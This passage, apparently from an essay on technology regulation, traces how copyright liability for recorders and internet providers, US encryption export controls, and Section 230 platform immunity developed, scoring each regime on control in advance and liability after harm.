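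When Stevens wrote in 1984 that Congress might well take a fresh look at the new technology, it was reasonable to expect a royalty. In 1908 the Supreme Court had ruled that the makers of player-piano rolls did not infringe composers' copyrights, and in 1909 Congress gave composers a fixed royalty on each roll. Cable companies won two cases about retransmitting television programmes, but the 1976 Act made them pay for much of it. West Germany had charged a levy on tape recorders since 1965.

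The levy never became law, partly because the number of voters who would have paid it grew every year. About 1 per cent of American homes with a television had a video recorder in 1980, 21 per cent in 1985 and 69 per cent in 1990. The studios also needed the levy less, because by the late 1980s home video brought them more money than American cinemas did.

The Court's decision also mattered because it determined which side needed Congress to act. After January 1984, manufacturers and viewers were content with the law, and the studios had to get a bill through both chambers over their opposition. If O'Connor had stayed with Blackmun, manufacturers would have needed a new law and would probably have had to accept a levy to get it.

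The dispute over digital audio tape ended differently. The recorders could make perfect copies of compact discs. Record companies were threatening to sue by the time the recorders reached the American market, and in 1990 songwriters and music publishers sued Sony. Manufacturers and the music industry then negotiated a deal, which Congress enacted as the Audio Home Recording Act in October 1992. Manufacturers pay 2 per cent of the wholesale price of each digital audio recorder and 3 per cent of the price of blank digital media. Each recorder must also contain a circuit that allows copies of an original but blocks digital copies of those copies. In return, copyright owners may not sue over the sale of the recorders or over noncommercial home taping of music.

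The main difference was that hardly any American household owned a digital audio recorder in 1992. Reactors in 1946 and modified crops in Europe in 1998 were also rare, and the law on them was also strict. But Sony had another reason to compromise, since it had bought CBS Records in 1988 and now sold both recorders and music.

Digital audio tape, the target of the 1992 law, never became popular, and people copied music on computers instead. In 1999 an appeals court held that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, fell outside the law because it copied files from a computer's hard drive, which also holds things other than music. This is the problem Collingridge described. Congress acted while the technology was still easy to regulate, but it could not yet tell which version would matter.

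### File sharing and the safe harbour

The Los Angeles Times reported that the 1984 rule had shielded the makers of CD burners and DVD recorders, but that few companies had needed to rely on it in court before the file-sharing suits.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 limited the rule for some products. It banned devices designed mainly to break the digital locks on copyrighted works. It also required new analogue video recorders to respond to a copy-protection signal on prerecorded tapes, though copyright owners could not use the signal to block taping of ordinary free broadcasts.

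The Act was more favourable to internet companies. Under its "safe harbour", a service that stores users' files does not owe damages for their infringements if it meets certain conditions, mainly following a procedure known as notice and takedown. A copyright owner notifies the service of an infringing copy, and the service promptly removes it and tells the user. If the user objects, the service restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner goes to court. A company that only provides internet connections has no file to remove, so it must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. Two years earlier, Congress had protected websites from most other claims over their users' posts without imposing similar conditions.

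File sharing tested the 1984 rule much harder than video recorders had. Napster kept a central index of the music its users shared, and in 2001 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the company was not doing what it could to deter piracy. The companies behind Grokster and Morpheus distributed software that let users find and copy one another's files without a central index of that kind, and two lower courts held that the 1984 rule protected them.

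In Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that a company is liable if it actively encourages infringement, even if its product also has lawful uses. The companies had advertised to former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files and earned more advertising revenue as use of the software grew. The Court added that a failure to prevent infringement would not be enough on its own to make a company liable.

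The justices disagreed about whether the software would have passed the 1984 test. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by two others, thought the evidence of lawful use was too thin. Justice Stephen Breyer, also joined by two others, noted that perhaps 10 per cent of the files were lawful, and that in 1984 only about 9 per cent of Betamax recordings were of programmes whose owners had testified that they did not mind. His comparison suggests that the 1984 test was very lenient. The Grokster rule mostly applies to companies that leave evidence of bad intentions, so a careful company could distribute the same software with much less legal risk.

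### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Sony Music and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal copying, and over about two years the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices. Each notice identified a connection that someone had used to copy music. Cox sent a warning after the second notice for an account and suspended service after further ones. After 13 notices, a subscriber risked losing the account.

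The two sides described this system differently in the Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 per cent of the infringement it was told about. An earlier court decision had barred Cox from using the 1998 safe harbour for the period in question.

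In 2019 a jury found Cox liable for wilfully infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 per work. The jury accepted two forms of secondary liability. Vicarious liability applies to someone who profits directly from the infringement and has the power to stop it. Contributory liability applied, in the lower courts' view, because Cox kept serving customers it knew were infringing. In 2024 an appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because Cox charged infringers the same as everyone else, and so did not profit directly from their infringement. The court upheld the contributory claim but threw out the $1 billion award and ordered a new trial on damages.

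On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ended the contributory claim as well. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable only if it induced the infringement, as in Grokster, or tailored its service to infringement, and that knowing some customers will infringe does not prove intent. Cox had done neither, since it had discouraged copying and people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

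Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the rule was too narrow. Grokster had left room for other kinds of fault-based liability, and she would have considered whether Cox had aided and abetted the infringement. In aiding and abetting cases, a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody has intentionally helped with the shooting. Cox's knowledge was much less specific, because each notice identified only a connection. Several people might share a home connection, and Cox also sold connections to universities, hospitals and smaller internet providers.

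Sotomayor objected mainly that the decision made part of the 1998 Act pointless. Congress had offered connection providers a safe harbour from liability if they dealt with repeat infringers, but the decision left them with no liability to be protected from. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who admitted that another company had cut him off for piracy. Cox's lawyer conceded that the safe harbour would no longer have any effect. Thomas answered that the Act creates defences, not liability, and bars courts from holding a failure to qualify against a provider.

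Thomas is right about what the text requires, but Sotomayor better explains why Congress wrote it. The decision also changed the law more than the unanimous result suggests. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) notes that the majority seemingly rejected a test that appeals courts had used for more than 50 years, under which a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. The Bloomberg Law commentary *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* (2026) argues that such a simple rule may prove complicated to apply, and that the Court should have explained the reasons behind it.

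Cox also goes further than the 1984 decision. Stevens had stressed that Sony's only contact with its customers was at the moment of sale, whereas Cox dealt with its subscribers every month and could have disconnected them. A company that runs an AI model as an online service is more like Cox than Sony, so this rule could protect it from liability for users' copyright infringement. It would not protect the company from liability for its own copying, which is the issue in most copyright suits over AI training.

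The Court has required similar proof of intent outside copyright. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023) it held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack by failing to remove the Islamic State's posts, and in 2025 it rejected Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers on similar grounds. These cases concerned deliberate wrongs by people other than the defendants. Cardozo's rule in MacPherson still applies to a manufacturer whose own carelessness makes a product dangerous. The leniency of the copyright cases may therefore not extend to a defective AI system that injures someone.

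### The scores

The 1984 liability score could almost be 0, since very few products have no substantial lawful use. The 1998 and 2026 rules both score 1, although internet providers had a strong incentive to act against repeat infringers under the 1998 rule and have almost none under the 2026 rule. Digital audio recorders have the strictest control score and the lowest liability score in the table because Congress protected their makers from liability in exchange for strict controls, much as it did with nuclear power in 1957.

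| Technology and date | Control in advance | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|
| US home video recorders, 1984 | 0: none | 1: only if the machine has no substantial lawful use |
| US digital audio recorders, 1992 | 2: mandatory limits on copying, plus a levy | 0: immunity for makers and home users |
| US internet services, 1998 | 0: none | 1: no damages if the service follows the safe harbour |
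| US internet providers, 2026 | 0: none | 1: only on proof of intent |

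## Encryption: export licences that the government gave up

In 1993, an American company needed a licence from the State Department to sell strong encryption abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and US law put it on the same list of munitions as tanks and body armour. By the end of 2000, the government had dropped most of the licence requirements, although Congress had not passed a law ending them and no final court ruling had struck them down.

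### A munition with civilian buyers

After the Second World War nearly all buyers of encryption were governments, so treating it as a weapon did little harm to business. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how that changed in the 1970s. In 1977 the federal government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for its own sensitive but unclassified data, and banks began to use it too. Academics had also just invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors, later supported a lawsuit against the export controls, so this account is not neutral.

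The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted control over cryptography research similar to the government's control over atomic secrets. It got only a voluntary arrangement in which authors could send it their papers for comment.

Export law gave the government much more power. A munitions licence covered a specific product and a named customer, and often took weeks or months to get. Officials could refuse a licence even if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere.

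No federal law restricted encryption inside the United States, but the export rules weakened it there too. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making two versions was expensive, and foreign customers would know they were getting the worse one, so many companies sold weak encryption to everyone.

### Why a 40-bit key is weak

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to approve exports quickly if the key was at most 40 bits long. There are 2^40 possible 40-bit keys, or about 1.1 trillion. If the encryption method has no flaw, an eavesdropper has to try keys until one works.

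Diffie and Landau write that a personal computer in 1992 could try every 40-bit key in "a month or so", which implies about 420,000 keys a second. Each extra bit doubles the work. The table gives the time needed to try every key at that speed and at a trillion keys a second. On average, a search would find the right key in half that time.

| Key length | Possible keys | At 420,000 keys a second | At a trillion keys a second |
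|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 30 days | 1 second |
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10^16 | 5,400 years | 20 hours |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 91 billion years | 38,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.6 × 10^25 years | 1.1 × 10^19 years |

Even a billion of the faster machines, working together, would need about 11 billion years to try every 128-bit key.

The 40-bit limit was not ideal for the NSA either. Its equipment had a fraction of a second to select a message for recording, and could not have sorted messages in time if even a few per cent of the world's traffic had used weak encryption.

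### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to let people have strong encryption if the government could get the keys. The Clipper chip, designed for telephones, encrypted each call with an 80-bit key. Each chip also had a permanent key, which the government would split into two halves and store with two federal agencies. At the start of a call, the chip sent that call's key, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves, decrypt the call's key and listen.

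The administration reasonably argued that courts could already authorise wiretaps, and that Clipper would keep wiretaps useful while protecting callers better than DES did. But the chip was voluntary, so a careful criminal could buy something else, and few foreign companies would want a telephone whose keys the American government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also showed that a user could defeat the system. The chip checked the block of data with a code only 16 bits long, so someone could try random blocks until a fake one passed, usually in under an hour. The government adopted Clipper as an official standard, but hardly anyone bought it.

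That same year Congress passed a law requiring telephone companies to build wiretapping into their networks. The law worked far better, probably because a small number of companies owned the networks and could not move them abroad, whereas anyone with a computer could write encryption software.

### Why support for the controls collapsed

The internet made encryption an ordinary commercial need, because shops and banks could not safely take payments online without it. Customers came to expect 128-bit keys, which cost no more to use than weak ones. American software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but the export rules discouraged companies from making it secure.

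Software was also easy to copy. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It soon spread abroad, and a federal grand jury investigated him. MIT Press then published the program as a book, in a typeface that a computer could scan easily. The government did not challenge the book, and it dropped the investigation in 1996 without giving a reason. The growth of open-source software, which anyone may read and change, made control harder still, because foreign programmers could add encryption to an American operating system exported without it.

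In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, published a report on encryption that Congress had requested. Opponents of the controls had expected it to back the administration, because many of the 16 panel members were former officials. Thirteen members received security clearances and could see classified evidence. The panel concluded that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages" and that companies should be able to export DES easily. Vermeer treats the report as the first step toward ending the controls, but Diffie and Landau saw no immediate effect on policy, and the government kept strict controls for three more years. The report's main effect was probably to make it hard to dismiss critics as people who hadn't seen the classified evidence.

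American officials also needed other countries to have similar rules. In 1998 they persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to lift controls on mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits. But members could interpret the agreement for themselves. Reports about Echelon, an American-led system for intercepting communications, then convinced many Europeans that the United States was spying on their companies, and European governments became more supportive of strong encryption. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it would end controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners.

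### The rules of 1996 to 2000

In late 1996 President Clinton moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which handles dual-use goods. The staff who had run the controls moved too. For 1997 and 1998, companies could export DES fairly freely if they promised to develop products with "key recovery", much the same idea as Clipper under a new name. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a purpose-built machine to find a DES key in 56 hours. Two months later the government dropped the key-recovery requirement and freed exports of DES and other 56-bit encryption, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

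Vice President Al Gore announced the main change to the export controls on 16 September 1999. The SAFE bill, which would have relaxed the controls, had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction and was on its way to the floor. Earlier versions had lacked the votes to override a veto. Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley. By changing the regulations before Congress passed a law, the administration kept the power to change them again.

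The Bureau of Export Administration published the new rules, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), on 14 January. They let companies export encryption of any key length to businesses and individuals in almost every country after a single technical review. An exporter who had heard nothing after 30 days could go ahead. Companies could also sell "retail" products, meaning widely sold ones, to foreign governments, but needed a licence to sell them other encryption products. Programmers could post open-source code online if they emailed the Bureau its web address or a copy. The embargo on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, stayed in place. In October, for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, the Bureau removed the waiting period and the separate rules for government customers.

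### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three people sued over the controls in the 1990s, arguing that code is speech. If it is, requiring a licence to publish code is a prior restraint, a rule that people must get the government's permission before they speak. American courts rarely allow such rules.

In 1994, Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether export controls covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that prints human-readable source code for several strong encryption methods. The department ruled that anyone could export the book but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government. He held that the export statute barred courts from reviewing what belonged on the munitions list. He assumed that the code was speech, but found that the government was restricting what the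 disk could do, not the ideas on it, so the rule had to pass only a fairly lenient test. Karn pointed out that foreigners could already get the code on the internet, but the judge said the president, not a court, should decide whether the control was still worthwhile.

An appeals court sent Karn's case back after the 1996 rule change, and in February 1999 a new judge agreed to hear evidence (Karn, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, 1999). After the 2000 rules, Karn agreed to let the court dismiss the case as moot. In a 2000 update to *The Applied Cryptography Case*, he wrote that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

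Daniel Bernstein did better in court for a while. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program that fitted on four printed pages. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn a file into a short code used to check that the file hasn't changed. He designed Snuffle to turn any good hash function into encryption, to show that the distinction made no sense. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish Snuffle. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge in California ruled for him in 1996 and 1997.

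In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held, by two votes to one, that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code can also run a computer. The majority answered that computers would soon obey spoken commands too, and that this should not let the government license speech. The dissenting judge thought that most people want encryption code for what it does, not for what it expresses. Bernstein did use code to express ideas, but most users do want it for its function, which makes it difficult to apply a single rule to all software.

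The panel's ruling was narrower than its reputation, because it objected mainly to how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export would conflict with national security or foreign policy. An application sent to the president had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. A system with clear criteria, deadlines and appeals might have survived. The government also did not argue that publishing the code would cause immediate harm, though it had made that argument about hydrogen bomb secrets in the Progressive case.

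The panel expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software. The weights of an AI model, which the United States set out to control in 2025 with a rule it later withdrew, are closer to object code than to source code, because people cannot read them as text. Bernstein's argument may therefore protect them less well.

On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court sent the case back to the trial court in April 2000 because of the new rules. Bernstein argued that they were still too strict, but in July 2003 the trial judge ruled that he lacked standing to sue because he had not shown enough of a threat to himself.

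Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998 because he found that such code mostly performs a function. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that national security could outweigh that protection and told the trial judge to consider the amended rules. Junger then settled rather than put the appeals court's ruling at risk. His case is the leading precedent for treating code as speech, but it did not decide whether the export controls were constitutional.

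### Whether the courts ended the controls

None of the SAFE bills became law, and the courts never enforced a ruling against the controls for long. The judge who ruled against them in 1997 suspended her own order about two weeks later, while the government appealed. Bernstein's supporters nonetheless often describe the outcome as a victory in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which backed his suit, describes the 1999 decision as a ruling that the controls were unconstitutional. Vermeer is more cautious but still credits legislation and free-speech cases with reducing the government's ability to enforce the controls.

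The lawsuits probably had some influence. Gore's announcement came four months after Bernstein's victory in the Ninth Circuit, and the new rules freed public source code, which the three plaintiffs wanted to publish. Diffie and Landau think the government was glad to avoid a Supreme Court ruling. In a statement reproduced in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights*, Junger similarly complained that the government escaped such cases by claiming it would not enforce the law as written.

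The threat of losing in court probably led to the exemption for open-source code in the 2000 rules. It explains much less about why the government also freed object code, which was most of what companies sold, because neither appeals court had ruled on object code. Pressure from industry and the approaching vote in the House better explain why the government ended the rest of the controls.

### What the controls achieved

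The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption. Vermeer thinks this very likely, although the people the NSA worried about most could still get strong encryption. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, say it worked for forty of its fifty years. Opponents had some reason to exaggerate its effect, since their complaint was that it made everybody less secure. Encryption also spread slowly because it was hard to add to existing systems and most customers did not ask for it. Most pages loaded in the Firefox browser were not encrypted until about 2017, long after the controls had gone.

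The government kept some controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the renamed export bureau, later removed a special exemption for key-recovery products because nobody needed it any more. But its 2010 rule, *Encryption Export Controls*, still set out submission, reporting and licence requirements for some products. In 2021 the Bureau stopped requiring emails about most public source code, but kept the requirement for code that uses non-standard encryption.

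The relaxed settlement survived the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. There was no evidence that encryption had helped the attackers avoid detection. As with steamboats and cars, a disaster was less likely to change the law on a technology if people did not blame the technology.

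The export controls damaged security long after they were relaxed. In the 1990s programmers built weak "export-grade" options into the software that protects web traffic, and many servers still accepted them in 2015, when researchers revealed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could alter the browser's request for a secure connection so that it asked for export-grade encryption. The server then sent a weak 512-bit public key, which some browsers wrongly accepted. Breaking such a key means splitting a large number into its two prime factors, which researchers did for about $100 of rented computer time. The attacker could then read or change the traffic. The NSA's own public website was among the vulnerable sites.

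European export controls did similar harm. In 2023 researchers revealed that an encryption method in TETRA, a radio standard that police forces in many countries use, reduced its 80-bit key to 32 bits. The 1992 personal computer could have tried all of those keys in under three hours. Even after a government relaxes an export rule, replacing the products designed under it can take decades.

### The scores

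The 1993 export score is the clearest. The 2000 score is 1 because the Bureau described its review as a way to classify products, "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction", and open-source programmers only had to send an email. Sales of specialised products to foreign governments would still score 3.

Liability hardly came up in the debate. The makers of encryption software were responsible for customers' crimes only if they meant to help. In 2019, for example, a court sentenced the chief executive of Phantom Secure to nine years in prison for supplying encrypted phones to drug traffickers. That was a criminal case, but it illustrates the intent the law requires. A customer who lost money because the encryption was faulty could in principle sue for negligence, which would score 2, though software contracts usually exclude most such claims.

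| Technology and date | Control in advance | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|
| US encryption exports, 1993 | 3: case-by-case licence for strong keys | 1: only on proof of intent |
| Encryption within the US, 1993 | 0: none | 1: only on proof of intent |
| US encryption exports, 2000 | 1: one review, then notice or reports | 1: only on proof of intent |

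## Online platforms: an immunity granted early and later narrowed

In 1996, Congress protected online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. Congress has narrowed that protection only once, in 2018, but courts have narrowed it much further. In March 2026, two juries found against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in cases about harm to young users. One of those juries also found against Google, which owns YouTube.

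### Two libel suits in New York

In the early 1990s, most people who talked online subscribed to a service such as CompuServe or Prodigy. Libel law could treat these companies as publishers or as distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, is responsible for a libel as if it had written it, while a distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the libel.

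CompuServe carried Rumorville, a gossip newsletter about broadcasting that another firm wrote and uploaded. Cubby, which had a rival product, sued over remarks including the phrase "start-up scam". In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a federal judge treated CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review the newsletter before subscribers could read it. CompuServe had no reason to know about the remarks, so it was not liable for them.

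Prodigy marketed itself as a family service, screened messages for offensive words, and appointed people to enforce its guidelines. In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on its Money Talk board that Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, had committed fraud in a share offering. The firm, whose president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud, sued for $200 million. In Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995), a New York state judge ruled that Prodigy's control over content made it a publisher, although its users posted about 60,000 messages a day, far more than its staff could read.

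After these two rulings, a service that removed some offensive posts risked liability for every libel it missed, while a service that removed nothing was fairly safe. The threat was limited because the Prodigy ruling came from a single state trial judge, and no other court had to follow it. Congress overrode the ruling within nine months.

### What Congress passed

Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote the response, and the House adopted it by 420 votes to 4 in August 1995. It became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, part of a large telecommunications law that President Clinton signed in February 1996. In their report on the final bill, the negotiators named the Prodigy ruling as one they meant to overrule.

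Under Section 230, nobody may treat an online service, or one of its users, as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protects a service when it leaves other people's posts up. A service is also not liable for removing, in good faith, material that it considers objectionable.

A service is still responsible for anything it wrote or helped to develop. Congress also excluded federal criminal, communications privacy and intellectual property law from the immunity, which is why services needed a separate safe harbour for copyright in 1998.

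The first major appeal involved Kenneth Zeran of Seattle. Six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, which killed 168 people, someone posted an advertisement on America Online for T-shirts joking about the attack and listed Zeran's phone number. He had nothing to do with it, and soon he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. America Online removed the first advertisement after he complained, but more appeared.

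In Zeran v. America Online (1997), Zeran argued that Congress had ruled out only publisher liability, so a service that knew about a libel was still liable as a distributor. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that libel law treats a distributor as one kind of publisher. It also reasoned that a service facing a possible lawsuit after every complaint would delete whatever anybody complained about. This practical argument is strong, because complaints take almost no effort to send. The court's reading of the statute is weaker, and Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that courts had given services more protection than Congress's words support. But other courts followed Zeran, so a platform that ignored complaints had the same protection as one that acted on them.

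The rest of the Communications Decency Act was much stricter. Anyone who knowingly sent "indecent" material to a minor online faced up to two years in prison. A judge blocked that rule a week after Clinton signed the act. In Reno v. ACLU (June 1997), the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules because they were vague and would have silenced much speech that adults had a right to read, since most websites had no affordable way to check a reader's age. Justice Stevens, who had written the Betamax opinion, also rejected the comparison with broadcasting, where scarce frequencies and a history of regulation had justified stricter rules.

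Congress had passed a strict rule on online pornography and a lenient rule on platforms' liability for users' posts, but only the lenient rule survived. A 1996 forecast that Congress would regulate the internet strictly would have been partly right about what Congress passed but wrong about the law in force by 1997.

### Why the immunity was so complete

The best-documented cause of the immunity is the fear that liability would discourage moderation, since both the sponsors and the negotiators pointed to the Prodigy case. Congress could have addressed that fear with a smaller change, by treating every service as a distributor whether or not it moderated. Zeran would then have had a claim worth taking to trial.

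Congress probably also granted the immunity in part because it hoped a small industry would grow. In the statute's opening findings, it praised the internet's growth and said it aimed to preserve a "vibrant and competitive free market" online. The Supreme Court estimated that about 40 million people used the internet at the time of the Reno trial. Google did not exist yet, and Facebook would not launch for another eight years.

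Harm from other people's posts was also hard to see. Congress did notice pornography and wrote criminal penalties for it, but libel victims like Zeran were few and had no lobby. Film studios and record companies had lobbies, and the copyright safe harbour of 1998 came with conditions. It passed two years after the immunity and covered many of the same companies, so the difference between the two laws probably comes from who stood to lose.

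Europe's law suggests that a young industry does not always get complete immunity. In 2000 the European Union protected websites from liability for users' material only if they did not know it was illegal, or removed it quickly once they knew. That rule would score 1 for liability, compared with 0 for Section 230. Europe had the same hopes for the internet, but no ruling like Prodigy to overrule and no decision like Zeran to widen the protection.

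### The 2018 exception

Backpage, a classified advertising site, carried ads for sex, some of them for trafficked children. Three victims sued, alleging that Backpage had deliberately designed the site to help traffickers, for example by stripping identifying data from photographs. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Boston held that Section 230 barred the suit, because such design choices were part of a publisher's work.

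A Senate investigation then found that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of trafficking. In April 2018, after a Senate vote of 97 to 2, Congress removed the immunity for certain sex-trafficking claims and state prosecutions. The law affected Backpage less than its supporters expected, because federal agents had seized the site five days before the president signed the bill, using their power to enforce federal criminal law, which Section 230 had never limited. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once. By then Craigslist had closed its personal advertisements rather than risk a lawsuit.

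Like the steamboat laws, the exception followed shocking harm to sympathetic victims. It also followed evidence that shifted blame from the traffickers to the site, much as Nader had shifted it from drivers to car makers.

### From users' posts to a product's design

In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles an hour. Shortly before, one of them had opened a Snapchat feature that displayed the phone's speed over a photo or video. The families of two of the men sued Snap, the app's maker, saying that many users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour.

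In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed the suit. Section 230 applies only if the claim treats the company as a publisher or speaker and the information came from somebody else. The families' claim met neither condition, because they accused Snap of carelessly designing a product, and Snap had built the speed display itself. It could have removed the feature without changing any user's post. The ruling essentially applies Cardozo's rule from MacPherson to an app, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2016 Backpage decision, which treated the site's design as publishing.

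Snap's speed display was an easy case because it was dangerous even if nobody ever posted the picture. A social media feed is a harder case because endless scrolling, automatic playback and recommendation algorithms determine which posts a user sees and in what order, as an editor does. An endless feed of dull posts would not keep teenagers awake, so some of the harm must come from the content. The plaintiffs can reply that the same videos would do less damage if the feed ended or the phone sent no notifications at night. Both points are right, because content and design cause the harm together. Night-time notifications are more like the speed display, while recommendation is more like editing.

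In 2024 another appeals court found a different way around the immunity, holding in Anderson v. TikTok that a platform's recommendations are its own speech, not information provided by someone else. On this view, a platform that claims free-speech protection for its algorithm gives up its immunity for what the algorithm recommends.

### The verdicts of March 2026

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that the company told the public its platforms were safe while knowing they exposed children to sexual exploitation. The state relied mostly on its Unfair Practices Act, which concerns a company's own statements and conduct. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026), a commentary by two outside authors, describes testimony about a policy that allowed 16 reports of predatory behaviour against an account before a ban. On 24 March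 2026 the jury found Meta liable. The company was ordered to pay $375 million, or $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations (Agraz, *Meta Ordered to Pay $375 Million in New Mexico Child Safety Case*, 2026).

The next day, a Los Angeles jury decided the case of a woman who had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively since early childhood. It found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn of the dangers. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 per cent to Meta, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

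Meta's $4.2 million share of the award equals about 37 minutes of its 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion. The verdict matters because many similar claims are pending, more than 3,000 of them in federal court alone. The same total award in each of those federal cases would come to $18 billion, though few are likely to reach a jury.

Meta argued that Section 230 and the First Amendment barred the Los Angeles verdict. On 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn it or order a new trial. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". She had told the jurors not to base liability on anything that Section 230 protects. Meta called the plaintiffs' theory an attempt to "improperly circumvent"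 the statute and appealed in July.

### Later rulings

In the second phase of New Mexico's case, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a harm to the whole community that a court can order whoever caused it to repair. He compared the platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution, and ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treating young people.

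Although the judge made Meta pay over the design of its product, he refused to order changes to endless scrolling or automatic playback. In his view, such features "require legislative or executive branch action" (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). An order against Meta alone would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors and might violate Section 230 and the First Amendment. Meta said it would appeal this ruling too.

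Four days later, the Ninth Circuit let the 3,000 federal suits continue. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that Section 230 provides "a defense against liability, not blanket immunity from being sued", according to The Next Web's *A US court just cleared thousands of social media harm lawsuits*. The companies therefore could not appeal before trial. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, call this a huge change because the statute's main benefit was to end bad cases early. Their concern is reasonable, since the cost of winning a lawsuit can bankrupt a small website. But judges can still dismiss weak claims early, and the ruling only prevents a company from appealing immediately when a judge declines to do so.

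Most other states settled their claims against Meta on 26 August, a week into a federal trial in Oakland, and the judge approved the deal the same day. The company agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the conditions. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. An independent auditor will check compliance.

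Meta owes about $5 billion of the total only if other large platforms accept similar limits, MLex (2026) reports. This condition makes sense for Meta because the limits hurt its business much less if teenagers cannot simply move to another app. Biedscheid also worried that teenagers would switch apps if companies were regulated one at a time.

The states thus used lawsuits to obtain the sort of rules that Congress had not passed. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, argued after the New Mexico verdict that such suits let officials punish platforms for their users' speech. The concern is fair, especially since encrypted messaging was among the features at issue in that case. A state could discourage strong encryption by making it expensive to offer, without reviving the licensing that the federal government gave up in 2000.

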